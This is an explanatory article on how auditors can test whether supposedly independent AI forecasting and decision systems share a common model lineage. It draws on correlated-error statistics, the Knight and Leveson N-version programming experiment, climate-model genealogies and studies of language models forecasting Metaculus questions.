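# Testing whether supposedly independent AI forecasting and decision systems share a common origin

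## What shared lineage is and why it matters when systems agree

Organisations increasingly ask several AI systems the same question and compare the answers. An AI forecasting system takes a question about the future and returns a probability, while an AI decision system returns a choice, such as approving or refusing a loan. Most current systems run on a large language model, a program that learned to predict text and whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. A system's lineage is the chain of models, weights and training outputs from which its maker built it. Two systems share lineage when their chains have any of these in common, and an auditor can look for the common element in the systems' behaviour or in their makers' records.

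Suppose a purchasing manager pays three vendors for forecasts and asks each whether a supplier will miss its spring deliveries. All three put the chance near 80%. If three analysts had reached that figure separately, she would have good reason to line up a second supplier. But if all three products pass her question to the same underlying model, their agreement gives her little more evidence than a single forecast would.

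Software companies already sell this kind of comparison. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a Model Council feature that sends a question to an OpenAI GPT model and an Anthropic Claude model and shows where their reports agree. Microsoft promises that the user can then choose "with higher confidence". Engelland, in *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, warns executives that models that agree may share blind spots, but ends by calling agreement among AI advisers a "green light".

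### How two systems can be related

Two systems are most closely related when they run the same model, with the same weights, and differ only in the proprietary layer each vendor puts around it. This layer can include instructions to the model, a search step, business rules or a correction of the final probability, and it can make one model look like two.

A derived model is made by changing existing weights. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, merging combines the weights of several models, and compression shrinks a model, for instance by storing each weight less precisely. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) contrasts derived models with models trained independently from scratch.

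Distillation does not fit neatly into that contrast. A developer trains a new model on an older model's outputs without copying its weights, so the new model may differ in size and design, and its developer may truthfully call it trained from scratch. But it has still learned its answers, including wrong ones, from the older model. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes a lineage test, lists distillation with fine-tuning, merging and compression among the operations that obscure where a model came from. For a buyer who wants separate opinions, distillation clearly counts as lineage.

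Overlapping training data does not count as shared lineage. Developers of large language models collect much the same public web pages, so models from two companies that never exchanged a file can end up with the same misconceptions. (The distinction is less clear when those pages contain many of a third model's outputs, because training on them is a diluted form of distillation.) A shared search service does not count either, although it also makes systems behave alike. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that models from five providers all shifted their forecasts after reading the same fabricated news article. But two systems do share lineage if they use the same language model to write their forecasts, because the forecasts then come from identical weights, whatever the vendors call the arrangement.

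### How many opinions N systems are worth

Under simple assumptions, the harm from shared errors can be calculated exactly. Suppose a buyer averages N systems' estimates of the same quantity. Each system's error has variance σ², and the mean correlation between two systems' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors have no linear relation and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by N² turns the sum into an average:

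variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The average of k fully independent systems would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the effective number:

**effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

For ten systems with ρ = 0.68, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more systems barely raises it. A hundred systems give 1.46, and as N grows the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.47 here.

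Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper limits on that number "remarkably low". Survey statisticians know the factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ as the design effect. It can be estimated without computing any correlation, by dividing the actual variance of the vote count by the variance expected if the votes were independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models each voted on whether a software package was relevant. Had they voted independently, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of about 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, roughly three times as large, so the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

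Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied the formula to AI agents that bet on answers. Across four small open models, the errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, and the errors of two different models 0.396. Ten agents would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents at the first correlation and about 2.2 at the second. In a simulated market made up of copies of one model, the effective number of traders stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the actual number rose from 5 to 40, and the market was no more accurate than a single copy. The agents chose between two answers to quiz questions about popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations; other researchers have measured correlations on forecasts of real events.

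The formula describes only the variance of an average. If ten systems were all ten points too optimistic on every question, their average would be too. But correlation ignores constant offsets, so ρ could still be zero and the effective number ten. The effective number also doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. The judges' errors correlated at 0.56, giving an effective number of 1.41, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven judges had an effective number of 3.83 but did slightly worse, at 91.5%, because several of its members were weaker.

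### Shared errors without a shared ancestor

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are competitors, and the 0.56 correlation between their judges' errors can be explained without a common ancestor. Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges from the same small Qwen model, using the same method and changing only the random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, less than those of the three judges from rival companies. The comparison is rough, since the test items and the way of reading off the verdicts differed, but it shows that we can't infer lineage from a correlation alone. Model names don't reliably predict which judges will make similar errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

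*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey, found similar results. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

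Why this happens is not settled. Begin and colleagues attribute it to preference optimisation, the stage of training that steers a model towards responses people prefer. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, it raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three different small models with a related method, the correlation among their judges fell slightly, by 0.02. Both results can be true, because the first experiment compared copies of a model and the second compared mostly different models, but neither explains the results for the frontier judges. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement also depends on how many answers a question allows and how tempting the wrong ones are. In forecasting, shared errors can also come from bad luck. If ten sound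 forecasters give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all ten miss by 80 percentage points in the same direction.

Shared errors do harm whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for nearly every question at least one of the fifteen had the right answer. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers who each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Polling models may still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for consensus as a check on reasoning, but it treats less correlated errors as the decisive condition.

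Correlated errors do harm whatever their cause, and they do not prove common ancestry. A buyer who only wants to know how far to trust agreement can measure ρ on past questions with known outcomes, without knowing the systems' lineage. Lineage matters for two issues that those past results cannot settle. A flaw found in one model may also be present in its descendants and affect their answers to questions nobody has asked them yet. A vendor may also advertise a system as independent when it is not.

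### Three kinds of evidence and three levels of access

An auditor can look for shared lineage in systems' behaviour, switch points and records. To test behaviour, she uses probes, which are inputs chosen because related models tend to respond to them alike and unrelated models tend not to. The pattern of responses is called a behavioural fingerprint. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so to interpret a fingerprint the auditor needs a null model, which is a stated assumption about how often independent systems would agree. She sets it by running the same probes on control models she knows to be unrelated.

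In the survey by Kim and colleagues, two Llama models from Meta, one a version of the other that can also read images, picked the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. This pair stands out even against the 60% average, which is a more useful baseline than random choice because almost any pair of models would look suspicious by that standard. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 also stand out, matching on 99.87% of roughly 3,000 shared errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Agreement this high is hard to explain by chance, but it doesn't show what the link is or in which direction it runs.

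A switch point, the input value at which a system's decision changes, is a narrower kind of behaviour. An auditor can find one by varying a single input, such as a loan applicant's debt, in small steps until the system changes from approve to refuse. Two systems can agree on every easy case and still have different switch points. *Stemma* uses the decision regions on either side of these points, on the premise that derived models often inherit the regions' fine structure, while independently trained models seldom reproduce it.

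Records, such as licences, training logs and signed statements of which base model went into a product, are a different type of evidence. They can identify an ancestor directly if they are complete and accurate.

The tests an auditor can run depend on her access to the systems. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services also return token probabilities, the model's probability for each candidate for the next word or piece of a word. These make every probe more informative because they show how likely the alternatives were. With white-box access, she has the models' weights and can compare the stored numbers directly. She may also have more access to one system than to the other. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses the term semi-black-box for methods that need the weights of the supposed ancestor but only the outputs of the suspected descendant. A developer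 who thinks a rival has copied its model can use these methods, but the purchasing manager can't, because she has nobody's weights and sees each model only through its vendor's proprietary layers.

### Error rates, and why screening many pairs misleads

Most lineage tests produce a similarity score for a pair of systems and flag the pair if the score passes a threshold. Suppose an auditor tries a test on pairs whose history she knows. The four related pairs score 90, 70, 60 and 40, and the five unrelated pairs score 65, 50, 30, 20 and 10. She sets the threshold at 55.

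The true positive rate is the share of related pairs that the test flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 68 removes the false alarm but makes the test miss one more related pair, so the true positive rate falls to 50% and the false positive rate to 0%.

AUC, short for area under the curve, summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. In the example, the related pair scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.85. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. A test with a high AUC can still have a high false positive rate at the threshold the auditor uses.

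The p-value for a new pair is the probability that an unrelated pair would score at least as high. If a new pair scores 80, it scores higher than all five unrelated control pairs. The usual cautious estimate counts the new pair among the controls, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1) / (5 + 1), or about 0.17. That is the lowest possible p-value with five controls, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99. A p-value is not the probability that the pair is unrelated, because that also depends on how common related pairs are.

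That last problem is most serious when someone screens a whole market. A hundred systems make 4,950 pairs. Suppose 50 of those pairs are related and the test is good, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related pairs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Unrelated pairs | 49 | 4,851 | 4,900 |
| All pairs | 94 | 4,856 | 4,950 |

More than half of the accusations are false. A false positive rate of 0.01% would bring the expected number of false accusations below one, but an auditor needs thousands of unrelated control pairs to show that a test performs that well. Many published methods lack such evidence, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the field for relying on thresholds and rankings without rigorous statistical guarantees. The purchasing manager faces less risk because her three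 vendors make only three pairs. At a 1% false positive rate, her chance of wrongly accusing any of them is at most 3%. Someone who screens thousands of pairs should treat a flag as a reason to test that pair again with fresh probes or ask the vendors for their records.

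## Earlier tests of independence: redundant software and climate models

Engineers and climate scientists were combining supposedly independent systems long before anyone polled language models. People in both fields assumed that systems built separately would make unrelated errors, and researchers later tested that assumption.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming is a way to make software tolerate bugs. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voter takes the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million. Airbus used a two-program system to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and engineers proposed another for shutting down nuclear reactors.

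Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, told them not to discuss the project with each other, and collected 27 programs. Each program read simulated radar data, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the entry test would not remove the same bugs from every program. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference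 program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

To work out how many coincident failures to expect, Knight and Leveson supposed that each program fails at random at its own observed rate. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none of the 27 fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

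P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

where each term in the brackets replaces one program's success with a failure. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure counts, that comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. The test statistic z, which measures the gap between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations, was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

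Some individual pairs are more striking than the total. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed 936 times in all, so independence predicts 323 × 936 / 1,000,000, or about 0.3 shared failures. The two universities are on opposite sides of the country, but an auditor who saw only these outputs might well conclude that one student had copied from the other. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities.

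They traced some of the coincidences to particular mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180° as well as 0°. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the mistake made the second fail. About half of the 45 faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

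One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. This alone can produce a large excess of joint failures. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand, and multiplying the two rates predicts that two programs will fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 100 in a million, even though the programs are unconnected. Researchers who use a null model that ignores difficulty will therefore find "dependence" almost anywhere.

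Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from about 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40 for a majority of three. The published counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment over the next few years. They objected that the programmers were students on a course, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was small, and that nobody had enforced the method's rules on isolation and communication. Avizienis conjectured that a proper process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. His group's own experiment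 had produced six versions of a flight-control program, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test. A voter compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different bugs, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether its versions' failures were statistically independent. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification dictated so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's own specification was six pages long and left the choice of algorithm to the programmer.

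They conceded that professional programmers might give different results from students but saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults whose failures correlated with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience. Their best evidence came from a NASA-led group, which had twenty programs written under a method close to UCLA's, tested them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group.

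The reply is convincing on the central point, although it comes from one side of a bitter dispute. Its claim is also narrower than the one people often attribute to the experiment. Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one small problem and said the result might not extend to others.

Showing that systems are independent is much harder. The official aviation standard requires critical failures to be "extremely improbable", which engineers commonly read as no more than one in a billion hours of operation, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. An auditor of AI systems has an easier standard to meet, but finding no excess agreement still shows only that any excess is too small for her number of probes to detect.

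Researchers have since repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and again found that voting did better on average than single programs. The programmers are less separate here than they were in 1986. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that someone who generates all the versions with language models has no separate teams and can vary only the model, the programming language and the prompt.

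### Family trees from climate model output

Climate scientists face a further problem because their models often share code. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from modelling centres around the world, and researchers commonly average the results and treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. But nobody designed the collection as a sample. Any centre with the resources and interest can contribute, and centres borrow components from one another.

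*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews attempts to detect this borrowing. Masson and Knutti (2011), and later Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), looked for it in the models' output. They compared how surface temperature and precipitation varied over space and time in control simulations, in which greenhouse gas levels and other outside influences stay fixed. They then used hierarchical clustering to build a family tree of the models from these comparisons.

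In its usual form, this method needs only the distance between each pair of models. Later studies in the same line used a simple measure, the root mean square difference, which is the square root of the average squared difference between two models' values across all locations. The algorithm joins the two closest models, treats them as a single item, recalculates the distances and repeats until everything is connected. For example, if models A and B are 1 unit apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart, A and B join first. If the algorithm averages C's distances to A and B, C then joins them at a height of 4.5.

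The resulting trees fit what was known about the code. Abramowitz and colleagues report a strong correlation between the character of models' output and the components they shared. Boé (2018) first counted the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components that models had in common, and found the same relationship. Even one identical component brought two models' results measurably closer. However, he had to judge whether components were identical by their version numbers, which modelling centres don't assign consistently.

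A clustering algorithm will draw a tree for any set of models, even unrelated ones, so the branches have to be checked against known histories. Remmers, Teuling and Melsen (2020) did this for hydrological models, which simulate the flow of water, in *Can model structure families be inferred from model output?* They built the models from a modular kit, so they knew the structure of each one. They found that trees made from the output recovered the true families poorly, and concluded that output does not reveal a model's structure. This doesn't necessarily contradict the climate trees, because recognising a near copy is easier than reconstructing a complete genealogy, and the two kinds of model differ greatly in complexity. It is still a reason to be cautious about inferring ancestry from the finer branches.

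Such trees can also be wrong for known reasons. Two models can reach similar temperatures through different mechanisms. Abramowitz and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as the comparison includes more variables. Two different treatments of clouds, for example, may also produce the same output because the rest of the model is insensitive to clouds. Since different parts of a model matter for different questions, two models may be effectively independent on one question and nearly identical on another.

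### A genealogy from code

Few climate models have public source code, so Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, used publications, CMIP's model descriptions and the modelling centres' websites to work out which models had inherited code from which. They traced 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, back to 14 original families.

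In CMIP6, the latest phase studied, three families supplied about 70% of the model runs, up from 52% in the phase before. One reason is that some models' code is easier to obtain. The largest family descends from an American model with public code, and the second from a European model that its owners license widely. Models with private code have few descendants outside their own centres. Developers often copy a model under a new name, so outsiders may mistake the copy for an independent model.

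Even with records, Kuma and colleagues had to use judgement. They traced the ancestry of each model's atmospheric part, because it contributes most to the uncertainty about future warming, although a model's ocean part may come from a different ancestor. They also separated two families that share an ancestor from the early 1980s, because both had since grown large and diverse. In a January 2023 version, they counted 12 main families instead of 14.

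Code genealogy and output trees agree in part. In CMIP6, the six models descended from the British model HadAM have closely similar climate feedbacks, which are the processes, such as changes in cloud cover, that amplify or dampen warming, so a tree built from those outputs would probably group them together. But the 17 models in the largest family, which come from several countries, vary widely, and a tree based on output alone could easily scatter them among other families. Kuma and colleagues warn that output trees can group independent models together and separate models that share a great deal of code. They see the code genealogy as a complement to the output trees rather than a replacement.

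### Giving relatives less weight

An analyst who knows which models belong to the same family can avoid counting each one as fully independent evidence. Kuma and colleagues' simplest scheme for this gives every family the same total weight and divides that weight equally among the family's models.

Take three models that estimate how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Models A and B belong to the same family and give 4.8°C and 5.0°C. Model C is unrelated to either and gives 3.0°C.

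| Model | Family | Estimate | Equal weights | Family weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.8°C | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 5.0°C | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | 2 | 3.0°C | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.27°C | 3.95°C |

Adding a third near copy of A would pull the equally weighted average up again, but would leave the family-weighted one almost unchanged.

The scheme counts A and B together as one model, which is exactly right only if their errors are perfectly correlated. By the effective-number formula, two models whose errors correlate at ρ count as 2/(1 + ρ) independent models. If all three models are equally accurate and C's errors are independent of the others', the combined weight of A and B should be 2/(1 + ρ) times C's. At ρ = 0.5, the pair should get 57% of the total weight rather than the 50% this scheme gives it. Kuma and colleagues' more detailed scheme follows the branches of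 the genealogy and divides the weight at each fork, so a distantly related model loses less weight than a closely related one.

Weighting by family noticeably changed the CMIP averages. With equal weights, the average feedbacks in the two latest phases differed by 67 milliwatts per square metre per degree of warming. Family weights reduced the gap to 37. Giving each institute equal weight increased it to 92, which suggests that a model's institute is a poor guide to its ancestry. The branch-by-branch scheme also reduced the gap in predicted warming from 0.47°C to 0.06°C, but it widened the gap in the initial energy imbalance caused by doubling carbon dioxide. Closer agreement between the phases doesn't prove that the weights are right, since there may be good reasons for the newer models to differ.

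### When similar models are similar because they are right

Weighting of this kind can also discard good evidence. Abramowitz and colleagues note that climate models should resemble one another to some extent, because they are all meant to represent the real climate. Where observations tightly constrain a process, good models will agree about it whoever wrote them. A centre may also build on another's model because it thinks that model is the best available, and a scheme that discounts both will then pull the average away from the better answer.

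Both points are sound, but they don't justify weighting all models equally. The largest families of climate models have the most accessible code, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, Herger and colleagues (2018) found that choosing models for performance alone, without accounting for dependence, can produce a worse average than choosing them at random. Kuma and colleagues report that in a comparison by Haughton and colleagues (2015), weighting by performance improved the average but worsened the estimate of its uncertainty, while weighting by dependence improved both.

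A better answer to the objection is to compare errors instead of outputs, as Knight and Leveson did. They counted only joint failures, because two programs can both give the right answer whether or not they are related. Pennell and Reichler (2011) applied the same idea to 24 climate models by measuring how similar their errors were, and estimated that the 24 were equivalent to about eight independent models. This method works only where the truth is known, which for climate models means the past. A model can match past temperatures well and still be wrong about how they will change.

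## Three language models forecasting the same 568 questions

Forecasting gives an auditor a large stock of past predictions with known outcomes, which climate science mostly lacks. Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events, has thousands of resolved yes-or-no questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from competing companies on 568 of them: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their makers have since replaced all three. For each question, the models received the title and background and had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1.

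Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happened and +0.7 if it didn't. He correlated the errors of each pair of models across the questions.

| Pair | All 568 questions | 414 questions after the leak check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.748 | 0.761 |
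| Claude and Gemini | 0.742 | 0.758 |
| Mean | 0.771 | 0.781 |

Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise" and counts them as equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters. The effective-number formula gives about 1.2 for a correlation of 0.77.

The second column excludes questions whose answers may have leaked. Some questions resolved as early as 2019, and Spiro ran the models in 2025, so the models' training data may have included the outcomes. He flagged a question as a likely leak if all three models gave the true answer a probability above 95%. Removing the 154 flagged questions left the correlations almost unchanged.

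This check was almost certain to leave the correlation about the same, because every model's error was close to zero on the removed questions. The covariance and the variances are averages over the questions. Dropping those questions barely changes the totals, which are then divided by 414 instead of 568. The covariance and the variances therefore rise by about the same proportion, and the correlation depends only on their ratio. The filter also misses any question whose answer only one or two of the models remembered. Such leaks would usually lower the correlation, because one model's error would be near zero while another's was large. Leakage is therefore a poor explanation for the high correlations.

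### How much of the correlation comes from the outcome

Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcome is enough to make two models' errors on the same questions rise and fall together. Suppose two unconnected forecasters who know nothing about the events pick forecasts at random around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. Both errors will be around −0.5 when an event happens and around +0.5 when it doesn't.

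Write f₁ and f₂ for the two forecasts and o for the outcome. The errors are f₁ − o and f₂ − o. Since f₁, f₂ and o are independent, the outcome is the only thing the errors share:

covariance of the errors = Var(o) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

variance of each error = Var(f) + Var(o) = 0.2² + 0.25 = 0.29

**r = 0.25 / 0.29 ≈ 0.86**

These two unskilled and unconnected forecasters have a higher error correlation than any pair in Spiro's study. The result doesn't depend much on the 50% base rate. If only a fifth of the events happen, Var(o) is 0.16 and r is still 0.80.

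The real models had some skill, which lowers the figure. Suppose each forecaster's forecasts average 0.3 higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The outcome then shifts the error by 0.7 instead of 1, so the shared variance is 0.7² × 0.25 = 0.1225. Adding 0.04 for the forecasters' separate variation gives 0.1625, so r = 0.1225 / 0.1625, or about 0.75.

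That example is close to Spiro's data. He reports each model's Brier score, which is its average squared error, and its average error. The Brier score minus the square of the average error is the variance of the errors, which averages 0.1625 across the three models, the same as in the example. But other combinations of skill and spread also produce this variance. If the standard deviation within each group were 0.3, the errors of unconnected forecasters would correlate at only 0.45, and much of the observed 0.77 would need another explanation. We can't tell which case applies because Spiro doesn't report the spread for the Yes and No questions separately.

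He compares his result with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. The comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar yes-or-no questions and use the same definition of error, because people's errors would contain the shared outcome too.

His practical advice still holds. Averaging the three models will remove little of their error, because averaging cannot remove the unpredictability of the events. But the same would be true of three forecasters with no common history, so the correlation does not show that the models are related, or even that they are unusually alike.

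### Separating the Yes questions from the No questions

Splitting the questions by outcome and correlating the forecasts within each group fixes this problem. Among questions that resolved Yes, every error is the forecast minus 1. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the outcome no longer affects the result, which measures only the agreement between the forecasts. For the two unskilled forecasters above, the correlation within each group is zero.

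Competent forecasters will still agree within each group because they draw on the same public evidence. Among events that happened, anyone who follows the news will give higher probabilities to the widely expected ones than to the surprises. Suppose that the probabilities supported by public evidence have a standard deviation of 0.2 across the Yes questions, and that each forecaster departs from them independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two forecasters' probabilities then correlate at 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, although neither has seen the other's work.

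An auditor can account for shared public evidence more safely by running control models on the same questions than by subtracting a measure of that evidence, such as the Metaculus community's forecast, and correlating what is left. Subtraction repeats the original mistake, because any error in the community's forecast would appear in both differences. With control models, the auditor has something to explain if two suspect systems correlate at 0.9 within the Yes group while pairs of unrelated models of similar accuracy correlate at 0.8, but not if the unrelated pairs also reach 0.9.

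### Did people start copying the models?

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' views, and this time he did allow for the outcome. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and measured how far the community's forecast moved between the start of that month and the following February. The movement correlated at 0.20 with the direction in which the models' forecasts would have pulled it. However, people and models may both move towards the truth as evidence accumulates. Once Spiro included the outcome in the regression, the models' pull was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.36).

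That is weak evidence of no influence. The analysis had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also hard to mislead, since their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084, about half that of Claude, the best of the three models.

He then compared biases by topic. Before ChatGPT, the models tended to overestimate the chance of events most on the same topics as the community did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training text. They may have, but five topics are very few, and people and models were scored against the same outcomes. The technology bias for the earlier period rests on 16 questions. If unusually few of those events happened, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology, wherever their forecasts came from.

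### Which model adds most to a team

Measuring the distance between forecasts directly also keeps the outcome out of the comparison. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) does this for five somewhat newer models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Its four authors all work for Mantic Technologies, a London company that builds forecasting systems. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b further trained on forecasting questions. All five used research gathered in advance, which probably brought their forecasts closer together.

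Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For forecasts a and b with average m, it is

JS(a, b) = ½ KL(a, m) + ½ KL(b, m)

where KL(a, m) = a ln(a/m) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − m)]

The divergence is zero when the forecasts are identical, and the same gap in percentage points produces a larger divergence near certainty. Forecasts of 60% and 80% have a divergence of 0.024, while forecasts of 79% and 99% have a divergence of 0.062.

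GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were both close to Gemini 3 Pro, although the three models come from different companies. Grok 4 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b were further away. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, were therefore not neighbours, so grouping the models by distance would not have grouped them by maker.

Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question, with no more than three from any one model. They tried all 101 combinations and scored them on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The best combination used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure how replaceable each of these models was, they found the best combination without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, and removing the fine-tuned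 model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Aitchison and colleagues say it helped the team because its forecasts differed from the others', and the mathematics of averaging supports the general idea. The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so if two models are equally accurate, adding the one that disagrees more with the team helps more.

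The particular ranking is less certain. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but they call the ranking robust and only the exact sizes indicative. A lead of 1.7 points per question over 113 questions is 192 points in total. On this scale, doubling the probability of the right answer adds 100 points to the score. The whole lead could therefore come from two surprising events to which the team with Grok 4 gave 20% and the team without it gave 10%. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it, which favours whichever model happened to be lucky on those questions.

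Two models can also diverge widely and still make related errors. If one always gives more extreme probabilities than the other, their forecasts will be far apart even if they rank every question in the same order. An auditor who wants to know whether one system derives from another should compare how they rank the questions as well as how far apart their probabilities are.

### Copies that differ and rivals that agree

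Two copies of a model can also diverge without any change to their weights. The simulated prediction market of Begin and colleagues provides a direct test. In it, ten copies of a small Llama model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The agents chose between two answers to quiz questions, and a wrong choice counted as an error. Two agents guessing at random would have uncorrelated errors under this definition, so the shared-outcome problem doesn't arise, although hard questions still make agents fail together.

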